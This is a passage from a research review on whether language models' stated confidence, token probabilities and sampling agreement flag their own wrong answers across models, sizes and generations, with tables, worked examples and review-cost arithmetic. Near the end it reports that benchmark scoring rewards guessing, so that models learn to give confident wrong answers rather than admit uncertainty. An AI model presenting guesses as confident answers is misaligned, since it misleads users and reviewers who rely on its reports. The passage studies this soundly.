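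The pattern is more reliable when averaged over all the models. Confidence discriminated best on applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (AUROC 0.750), and worst on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, since the applied questions had the lowest accuracy of the six groups (82.8%), while the humanities had the highest (92.2%) but a middling AUROC (0.688).

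Cacioli suggests that applied questions depend on recalling specific facts, so the model has a clearer signal of whether it can recall the answer, while plausible steps on a formal problem can lead to a wrong answer. Del and colleagues found nearly the opposite order in models that reasoned at length, with the best discrimination in maths and the worst in law. The results are compatible if working through a maths problem reveals mistakes that answering immediately would not, but no study has tested this on the same models and questions.

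### Rankings that change with the test

A model's AUROC rank in the Atlas doesn't carry over to other ways of asking for confidence. Twenty of the 33 models also took a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and the rank correlation between their AUROC on that test and in the Atlas was 0.00. Three Gemma 3 models whose stated confidence was close to useless on MMLU made usable keep-or-withdraw decisions.

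*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) found a similar contrast within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models when it rated its confidence from 1 to 10 on 24 questions. It had the worst score when it used a scale from 0 to 100 on 12 factual questions, because it rated its confidence at 100 eleven times and 95 once. Both tests are tiny, but the second result is hard to attribute to chance, since ratings that are almost all the same can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

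Brier scores complicate comparisons further, because they improve with accuracy even if confidence becomes no more informative. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models three times on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The last column below compares each model's Brier score with the score it would have received if it had always reported a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

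| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Improvement on constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −48% |
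| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 50% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the raw score, but Gemini has higher accuracy and less informative or less well-calibrated confidence. GPT-5's apparent advantage over its smaller versions disappears after the adjustment. Across all 15 entries, which include GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, the rank correlation between accuracy and a better Brier score is about 0.91. It falls to about 0.69 for the adjusted score, so accuracy explains only part of the trend.

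These percentages still mix calibration with discrimination, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report AUROC. Refusals also affect the percentages. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, often because it declined to quote copyrighted text, and the scoring rule treated each of these as a random guess with 25% confidence. That is much better calibrated than the confidence a model would typically have stated for a guess.

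The choice of questions also makes discrimination easier. A quarter have deliberately unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and another quarter are calculations that were easy for nearly all the models. A model can therefore score well by recognising the type of question, without detecting errors in its own calculations.

### A rise with size in reasoning models

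The clearest upward trend comes from Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*. They tested seven reasoning models on three sets of hard questions. Besides stated confidence, they measured hedging in the models' reasoning by dividing the number of hedging words, such as "maybe", by one plus the number of checking words, such as "verify". The SELFDOUBT score combines this ratio with stated confidence. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

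Four of the models have published sizes. These are their AUROCs, averaged over the three sets:

| Model | Stated confidence | Hedging ratio | SELFDOUBT score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.729 | 0.756 | 0.788 | 0.752 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.765 |

Stated confidence improved the most with size, while the hedging ratio didn't improve. In the smallest model, though, the hedging ratio was far more informative than stated confidence. This suggests that the reasoning of even a 4-billion-parameter model contains good evidence of its mistakes, and that larger models are better at turning such evidence into a confidence score.

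Four models from two families can't establish a law of scale, and the developer also changes between the 14 and 20 billion parameter models. Among the three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.840 for stated confidence and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.590, a larger gap than between the smallest and largest open models.

The earlier medical comparison of GPT models, with 108 cases per model, shows how few mistakes such trends can depend on:

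| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

There are probably even fewer independent mistakes than the table suggests, because the 108 cases are 36 patient histories, each worded three ways. GPT-5.5 has no AUROC because it gave no wrong answers to compare with its right ones. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence, but finding out whether it is less confident when it is wrong would require a harder test.

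### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, found no upward trend when they used token probabilities and variants of P(True) instead of stated confidence. They had five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 to GPT-4.1, answer three sets of questions, and calculated confidence in nine ways. In some, the model judged a single answer. In others, it chose among four of its own answers, sometimes with "none of the above" as an extra option.

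The table shows the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC that each model reached with any of the nine methods:

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.6% | 0.708 | 64.3% | 0.622 | 45.1% | 0.670 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 64.4% | 0.692 | 65.3% | 0.649 | 43.6% | 0.743 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.4% | 0.731 | 52.0% | 0.689 | 31.7% | 0.693 |
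| Gemma 4 E4B | 50.9% | 0.734 | 41.6% | 0.697 | 20.8% | 0.696 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 40.0% | 0.618 | 36.1% | 0.719 | 21.5% | 0.736 |

On MMLU, AUROC fell steadily as the models got larger. On the other two sets, AUROC showed no consistent trend with size, and the most accurate model never had the highest AUROC. Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is ordinary AUROC, so it measures discrimination, not calibration.

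The study's design could hide an advantage of larger models. Picking the best of nine methods on the test questions themselves inflates every model's results, perhaps some more than others. The prompts also left out MMLU's answer options, and questions that begin "Which of the following" make little sense without them. Answers to such questions may be easy for a model to flag as likely wrong, which would raise AUROC for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

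How well GPT-oss-120B's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones depended heavily on the signal used. Its P(True) for a single answer was at chance on all three sets, with AUROCs of 0.509, 0.506 and 0.500, but the total probability of its answer had an AUROC of 0.743 on the medical questions, the highest in the study. This model normally reasons before it replies, so the probability of "yes" or "no" at the start of its reply may be a poor guide to the judgment it would reach after reasoning.

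The study is good evidence that a small model's confidence can rank its answers about as well as a large model's. It doesn't contradict the rise in stated confidence among reasoning models, because it tested other signals and didn't let the models reason about whether their answers were right. Equal AUROC also doesn't make two models equally useful. If one makes twice as many mistakes, a reviewer has to check many more of its answers to reach the same final accuracy.

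### Confidence as a shared sense of difficulty

A model can get a high AUROC just by tracking how hard each question is, so a survey may tell us little about how well each model knows its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this with 20 models and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming.

They asked for a yes or no instead of a number. For questions from a reading test called SQuAD, for instance, they removed the passage that contained the answer and asked each model whether it could answer without the passage. Developers train their models to use numerical scales differently, so an 80 from one model may correspond to a 95 from another. A yes or no avoids part of that problem, but models can still differ in how readily they say yes. The analysis allows for this by assuming that each model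 says yes when an underlying signal passes a threshold specific to that model.

On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in these underlying signals. The ranking of questions by difficulty was largely the same across models, which differed mainly in their thresholds. The rankings were less similar on legal questions and on MMLU-Pro, and the method's assumptions did not hold on some of the maths and programming benchmarks.

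Moran and Whiting's main test compares models in pairs. Suppose model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflect each model's own abilities, A should answer correctly and B incorrectly more often than the reverse. The test measures this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in success and 1 if they match perfectly.

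The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the competition maths problems of OmniMath and 0.072 on another maths set. In most cases, differences in the models' overall accuracy and confidence explain even these small values. If A is a strong model that usually answers yes and B is a weak one that usually answers no, the more confident model will usually do better, even if neither model's confidence reflects its ability on a particular question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every dataset except the second maths set.

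The exception was pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median τ was 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem while they were supposed to be judging whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as only what a model can tell without attempting the problem. But a reviewer has no reason to exclude it, since confidence based on a real attempt would help find errors.

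They also asked whether a model's own confidence predicts its success better than the other models' confidence does. For each benchmark they chose at least one typical model and asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times. They compared the share of "yes" replies with the average of one reply from every model:

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, its own confidence | AUROC, average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
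| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Legal questions | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Maths | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The average did at least as well in every case except MMLU-Pro, where the difference was negligible. However, an average over many models is less noisy than any one of them, so it could do better even if each model's confidence contained some information specific to that model.

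The yes-or-no format probably loses some of that information too. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure both answer yes, so the pairwise test can't use the difference. Moran and Whiting found that a simple classifier that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the text before the reply predicted success better than the replies did on three of the six benchmarks. On the legal questions, its AUROC was 0.788, against 0.474 for the model's own replies.

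The title of their paper therefore overstates the evidence. Kadavath and colleagues did find a private component when they trained two models to predict their own success, but it shifted the predictions by only five to seven percentage points. Both studies suggest that what a model can report before an attempt is mostly how difficult the question is in general. Models in the Atlas stated their confidence together with an answer, so their scores could include more self-knowledge, but nobody has separated that from general difficulty in the Atlas data.

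### False trends from scoring errors

Surveys compare models that write in different styles, so software that handles one style badly can create a false trend. Cacioli's study of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters originally found that more accurate models had less informative token probabilities, with a rank correlation of −1.00. That would have been a worrying sign for more capable models.

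The scoring program accepted an answer if it matched or closely resembled a known correct answer. It often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. Compared with human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The revised program also accepts an answer that contains the correct one, which raised agreement with people from 76% to 86%. These are the results on TriviaQA before and after the correction:

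| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Information, before | Information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Before the correction, Mistral, the wordiest model, appeared to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence. Its token probabilities probably predicted, in part, whether its answer would be short enough for the program to accept. After the correction, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six.

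The correction is incomplete. People judged 18.4% of the answers the new program still rejects to be right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4. The paper also still describes Gemma 2's confidence as the least informative on both sets, but Mistral is lower in the corrected figures for Natural Questions (0.085 against 0.108).

When each model answers only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which it is most confident, Llama 3 8B Instruct reaches 82.8% accuracy and Gemma 2 reaches 80.1%, although Gemma 2 is more accurate on the full set. The models with more informative confidence gained more from abstention, in exactly the order that the information measure predicted.

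The first version of the Atlas had a different error. Its software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a confidence value in a reply, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. Cacioli reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model. Since GPT-oss-20B did much better with a sixth of the parameters, he concluded that how developers train a model matters more than its scale.

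A simple calculation reproduces the false result. The model was right about 90% of the time, both on answers with a filled-in confidence value and on the others. Its real confidence values had an AUROC of 0.800. If those values were all above 50, the answers with a filled-in value were all tied at the bottom of the ranking, right or wrong. Combining the two groups then gives an AUROC of 0.53.

Cacioli withdrew the claim about training and scale. The correction doesn't support the opposite claim, because the remaining 518 answers aren't a random sample and the two GPT-oss models now have almost the same AUROC. He also withdrew a statement, based on another scoring error, that DeepSeek-R1's keep-or-withdraw decisions were the reverse of what they should be.

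Wrong answer keys are harder to notice, and they do the most damage to the results of the strongest models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer marked as correct, and two models answer all 30 properly. One makes 40 real mistakes on the rest and the other makes 400. Both have an AUROC of 0.9 for their real mistakes. The 30 answers wrongly marked as mistakes look like any other right answers, so their AUROC is 0.5. The measured values are

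$$\frac{40 \times 0.9 + 30 \times 0.5}{70} \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{400 \times 0.9 + 30 \times 0.5}{430} \approx 0.87$$

The more accurate model appears much worse at flagging its mistakes, although the two are equally good at it.

Pandey and colleagues found that this effect can be large among the most confident answers. In their study, 1,384 answers came from reasoning with no hedging words, and 54 of them were wrong according to the answer keys. One of the researchers checked these 54 by hand and judged that 30 were due to faults in the key or the grading, 16 to ambiguous questions and only eight to real mistakes. Another reader might classify some of the ambiguous cases differently, and bad keys should be less common among less confident answers. But if a strong model makes only 70 or 80 apparent mistakes on a test, a few dozen bad keys could account for much of its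 apparent failure to distinguish those mistakes from correct answers.

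## Successive generations on the same questions: which errors remain

Finding out which mistakes disappear when a developer releases a better model requires asking the older and newer models the same questions, so surveys can't show it. In such comparisons, newer models often correct errors that older models made confidently, but they also get some questions wrong that older models got right. On the errors that remain, the newer models are less confident in some cases but not in others. The evidence that confident errors outlast uncertain ones comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes on factual questions, with confidence measured by how often a model's repeated answers agree.

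### The selection argument

A better model's errors should be harder to flag, because progress would remove uncertain errors first and leave the confident ones. When a model is uncertain, it often assigns the right answer a substantial probability, so a small improvement can be enough to change its choice. Correcting a confident error takes a larger change.

Suppose an older model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 questions and its successor makes 40. Both models have low confidence in a fifth of their right answers, and a reviewer checks every low-confidence answer.

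| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence errors | 60 | 10 |
| High-confidence errors | 40 | 30 |
| Confident share of errors | 40% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Answers reviewed | 240 | 202 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 30 |

The newer model makes fewer confident errors than the older one, even though its confidence is almost useless for finding its mistakes. When confident errors make up a larger share of a model's errors, users won't necessarily encounter more of them.

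The argument rests on three assumptions, any of which may not hold. The first is that the newer model corrects uncertain errors at a higher rate than confident ones (here 83% against 25%). If the two rates were equal, the confident share of errors would stay at 40%. The other two are that the newer model makes no new errors and that it is as confident as the older model in the errors they share.

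### Two routes to a higher AUROC

Cacioli distinguishes two ways discrimination can improve between generations. In error removal, the newer model stops making confident errors that lowered the older model's AUROC. In better monitoring, the newer model still makes those errors but is less confident in them.

Suppose the successor to the older model in the example fixes 30 of the 40 confident errors and changes nothing else. AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.83. If the successor instead makes all 100 errors but assigns low confidence to those 30, AUROC rises to 0.85. In both cases, a reviewer who checks every low-confidence answer misses only 10 errors. Without review, 70 errors remain in the first case and 100 in the second.

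Error removal has this effect only if it favours confident errors. Fixing errors at random would leave AUROC unchanged on average.

### Paired results from the Atlas

Cacioli's Atlas, the survey of 33 models on MMLU questions, includes several generations of some model families. For each pair below, Cacioli took the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 and checked how the newer model answered them.

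| Older and newer model | Confident errors by the older model | Fixed by the newer model | Mean change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

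Confident errors are clearly not permanent. Every newer model fixed at least a third of them, and Gemma 4 fixed more than four fifths.

It is much harder to tell whether newer models fix uncertain errors first, because the older models made so few of them. Gemma 3 27B stated a confidence of at least 70 in all but one of its 322 errors on the shared questions, and Opus 4.1 did so in 80 of 86. The published counts imply that Opus 4.7 fixed 36 of those 80 confident errors and only one of the other six. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the selection argument, but six errors are too few to draw a conclusion from.

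The share of errors that were confident also fell between the first two Opus models, from 93% for Opus 4.1 (80 of 86 errors) to 84% for Opus 4.5 (66 of 79). All the Opus models in the table were 94–95% accurate, so these comparisons are better evidence about changes in confidence than about what happens as accuracy rises.

Average confidence fell from 89.1 to 81.2 on the errors that persisted from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring, which is consistent with the rise in AUROC from 0.708 to 0.798. Some of the fall could be regression to the mean, because the questions were chosen for the older model's high confidence. But the same selection produced no fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, so this effect is probably small here.

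Opus 4.5 is probably better than Opus 4.1 at recognizing which questions are hard. Average confidence also fell, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right. As a result, among the questions that Opus 4.1 had got confidently wrong, Opus 4.5 was slightly less confident when it was right than when it was still wrong.

Gemma 4 seems to have both removed errors and reordered its confidence relative to Gemma 3. AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 while confidence in the remaining errors barely moved, which suggests error removal. But removal can't easily explain all of the rise, since nearly all of Gemma 3's answers had high confidence, right or wrong. Confidence rose from 94.8 to 97.2 on the errors Gemma 4 fixed and fell by 2.7 points on those it didn't, and small differences like these near the top of the scale can change AUROC a lot. The two models also ranked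 questions quite differently by confidence, with a rank correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.75–0.85 for the Claude pairs.

Cacioli reran one model, GLM-5, on the same 598 questions three months later with the same prompt and settings, which gives an idea of the noise. GLM-5 made 35 errors in the first run and 38 in the second, and the rate of agreement between the runs implies that it fixed about three errors and made about six new ones. Noise of this size can't explain a newer model fixing a third of its predecessor's errors. But GLM-5's AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759 between the two runs, about two thirds as much as it rose from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. With one benchmark, one prompt and a few dozen remaining errors per pair, differences in AUROC between generations are only suggestive.

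A newer Opus model was also less overconfident on a harder test. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on them. On the questions whose text or answer they had revised, accuracy rose only from 48% to 50%, but calibration error fell from 39 to 27 percentage points. Higher accuracy can explain little of that drop, so Opus 4.6 must have stated lower confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was concentrated on wrong answers.

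### Errors that are new

More than a third of a newer model's errors can be on questions that its predecessor answered correctly. In the Atlas, Opus 4.7 made 80 errors, 31 of them on questions that Opus 4.1 answered correctly. The same was true of 32 of Gemma 4's 89 errors relative to Gemma 3, and 48 of DeepSeek-R1's 119 relative to V3.2. The selection argument doesn't cover these new errors. Opus 4.7's average stated confidence in them was 71.5, which makes many of them easy to flag. The averages were 84.6 for R1 and 90.8 for Gemma 4.

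In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured such changes more carefully by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The study covered two updates of small open models. Llama 3.1 was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3, but it did clearly better on 11.0% of questions and clearly worse on 10.3%. Qwen3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, and did better on 15.3% of questions and worse on 12.7%.

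Among questions where Qwen's accuracy clearly changed between generations, the median change was nine answers out of ten. Many of these questions therefore went from almost always right to almost always wrong, or the reverse. If the new wrong answers also agree with one another, sampling-based confidence won't flag them.

The ten-sample test also showed that, for the Llama pair, single answers missed 42% of the clear changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not clear. The Atlas used one answer per question, so its lists of fixed and new errors will omit some clear changes and include some unclear ones.

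The earlier study *MUSCLE* found that updates with smaller accuracy gains introduced more new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked whether confidence could identify such errors. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured confidence with option-letter probabilities for multiple-choice questions and average token log-probabilities for longer answers.

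On multiple-choice MMLU-Pro questions that the older model had answered correctly, the newer model's confidence separated new errors from answers that stayed right with an AUROC of 0.82–0.85, partly because questions that both models get right tend to be easy. New errors were much harder to flag in worked solutions to the competition problems in MATH, where AUROC was 0.57–0.68.

When Sheng and Lu included every MMLU-Pro question, AUROC fell to 0.59–0.63. This changed the task, because the comparison group now included errors that both models made, and the newer model may have low confidence on those too. The drop therefore does not by itself show a collapse in discrimination. Low confidence can indicate a likely error without indicating whether the error is new, and a reviewer usually needs to know only that an error is likely.

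### Consistent errors as models grow

The best support for the selection argument comes from comparing models of different sizes rather than different generations. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

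As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors. This result is even less favourable than the constructed example, where confident errors fell by a quarter.

Tan and colleagues then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. These are average AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the two sets of questions:

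| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Variety of meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The sampling result is almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors are defined as those where the samples agree. The fall in the other signals is more informative. P(True) and the classifier were still well above chance, so the models contained some evidence against answers they gave every time.

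Llama 3.1 70B made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. Errors are less independent between models from the same family. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual hallucinations, the questions that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong overlapped by 65.8%.

Tan and colleagues counted errors at each size without following individual questions. A stable count could mean that the same errors persist, but it could also mean that larger models repeat their most common answer more often, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports an example of more repetition without any gain in accuracy. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of hard science questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1 mini. The larger model's most common answer was right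 slightly less often (48% against 52%), and it was wrong in 48% of the high-agreement cases, compared with 36% for the smaller model.

Harder questions may not follow the same pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split each model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which comes from differences between its answers. Their measure of inconsistency is

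$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model's inconsistency can be measured as the share of its error that comes from variation. This share is 0 if the model repeats the same error every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from variation. One study measured this in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which reasoned before answering MMLU questions, and judged a question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. As the models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, although this trend was noisy.

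The two studies are compatible if the selection argument applies mainly to questions that a model can answer from memory. On problems that require long reasoning, a larger model can still fail in a different way each time, which repeated sampling can reveal.

Voting can itself produce the selection effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini on hard science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. The remaining errors were more consistent, so a system that votes to raise accuracy also loses some of the variation between attempts that could have helped it flag mistakes.

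### Errors in the answer key

Wrong answer keys can also make confident errors seem to persist from one generation to the next, and they distort the strongest models' results the most. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the percentage of mislabelled or badly written questions was higher than the error rate reported for frontier models.

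Wrong labels also affect results in image classification. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on a set of difficult images. For each of the five most accurate models, 42–48% of the errors were on images that the paper's checks flagged as mislabelled.

Correcting a benchmark's questions can change how overconfident a model appears. On the revised questions in HLE-Verified, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six developers and found that 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80. A provisional review of the scoring removed many of these confident errors and lowered the share to about 50%.

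The Atlas scored answers against MMLU's answer key, which may contain mistakes, so some of the 52 confident errors that persisted from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 may be correct answers. A model that lowered its confidence on those would appear better at recognizing its errors when it had only become less confident in correct answers.

### What review costs as accuracy rises

Even if AUROC stays the same, finding each error takes more work when errors are rarer. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the confidence scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of right answers follow one with mean $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The scores can be any rescaling of confidence that preserves its order. The distance between the two means is then

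$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) uses the same conversion.

A reviewer who wants to catch 80% of errors has to check every answer with a score below 0.84. This also includes a share $\Phi(0.84 - d)$ of the right answers. For accuracy $a$, the number of reviews per 1,000 answers is

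$$1000\,\bigl[\,0.8\,(1-a) + a\,\Phi(0.84 - d)\,\bigr]$$

At an AUROC of 0.80, $d$ is 1.19 and the reviewer checks about 36% of the right answers. With 70% accuracy, the reviewer checks 240 errors and about 255 right answers.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.80 | 495 | 240 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 386 | 40 | 10 | 9.6 |
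| 95% | 0.65 | 626 | 40 | 10 | 15.6 |

If accuracy rises from 70% to 95% and discrimination stays the same, the number of answers a reviewer must check to find one error rises from about two to about ten. If AUROC also falls to 0.65, it rises to about sixteen. Checking answers at random would take 20 reviews per error at 95% accuracy, so using confidence with an AUROC of 0.65 to choose which answers to check saves only about a fifth of the reviews. To keep finding one error in every two reviews, the more accurate model would need an AUROC of about 0.96.

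The more accurate model is still better for the user. Without any review, it leaves 50 errors, fewer than the 60 that remain after 495 reviews of the less accurate model's answers. Getting the less accurate model down to 10 missed errors would take about 808 reviews, more than in either of the other two cases. Operators who need almost no errors face a difficulty, because each further reduction in errors takes more reviews than the last.

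Real results can be close to the normal model's predictions. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports error rates of 13.2% and 7.6% for sentiment classification on two datasets. Among the least confident tenth of predictions, the rates were 42.2% and 33.6%. The normal model would produce these concentrations of errors at AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.82. The study's main confidence signals had AUROCs between 0.695 and 0.822 across its datasets.

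The normal model underestimates the number of reviews needed when many errors have the same confidence as right answers. In the constructed example, the newer model makes 40 errors in 1,000 answers. Suppose its 10 uncertain errors have lower confidence than every right answer, while its 30 confident errors can't be distinguished from right answers by confidence. Its AUROC is then 0.625. The first 10 reviews find 10 errors, but after that the reviewer is checking at random and needs about 33 reviews to find each error. Catching 80% of the errors takes about 736 reviews, compared with 658 under the normal model with the same AUROC.

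Some recent models' confidence is closer to this second pattern. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol judge whether texts contained hallucinations. Both models' errors, much like their correct decisions, were most common at the highest confidence level, especially for Sol.

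## Deployed frontier models: when they answer wrongly and when they abstain

Users of a deployed chatbot rarely see a confidence score. They see either an answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know", and abstention tests count how often each happens. The results depend on how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and on how high that confidence must be before it answers. Developers set this threshold through training, deliberately or not. A single test can't separate the two factors because it measures each model at only one threshold.

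A hypothetical example shows how much the threshold matters. On a set of 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model has 95% confidence in its answers to 400, 60% in its answers to 200, and 10% in its answers to the other 400.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 540 | 460 | 0 | 54% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 500 | 100 | 400 | 83% |
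| Answer above 90% confidence | 380 | 20 | 600 | 95% |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows, and so is its error discrimination, measured by AUROC over all 1,000 questions. Wrong answers fall from 460 to 20 only because the model answers less often. For the same reason, a model that never abstains may still be able to distinguish its doubtful answers very well internally, but this test cannot show whether it can.

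### Larger models that avoided fewer questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Early models often avoided the question. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, did so far less often and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked these errors, even on hard questions.

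The study covers models only up to GPT-4, so it is now dated. It also doesn't show that the newer models had lost any self-knowledge. An avoidant reply could be either a digression or an admission of ignorance, and a model that rambles when asked to add two numbers isn't judging its own ability. When it is trained to answer the question, it stops rambling and its errors become visible.

### When guessing pays

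*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers would end up with models that answer too readily. Even a calibrated model is expected to make some errors after pretraining, because text contains many arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from anything else. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most popular benchmarks give that reply zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores teaches the model to guess.

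The confidence above which guessing pays follows from the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$, which is above zero when

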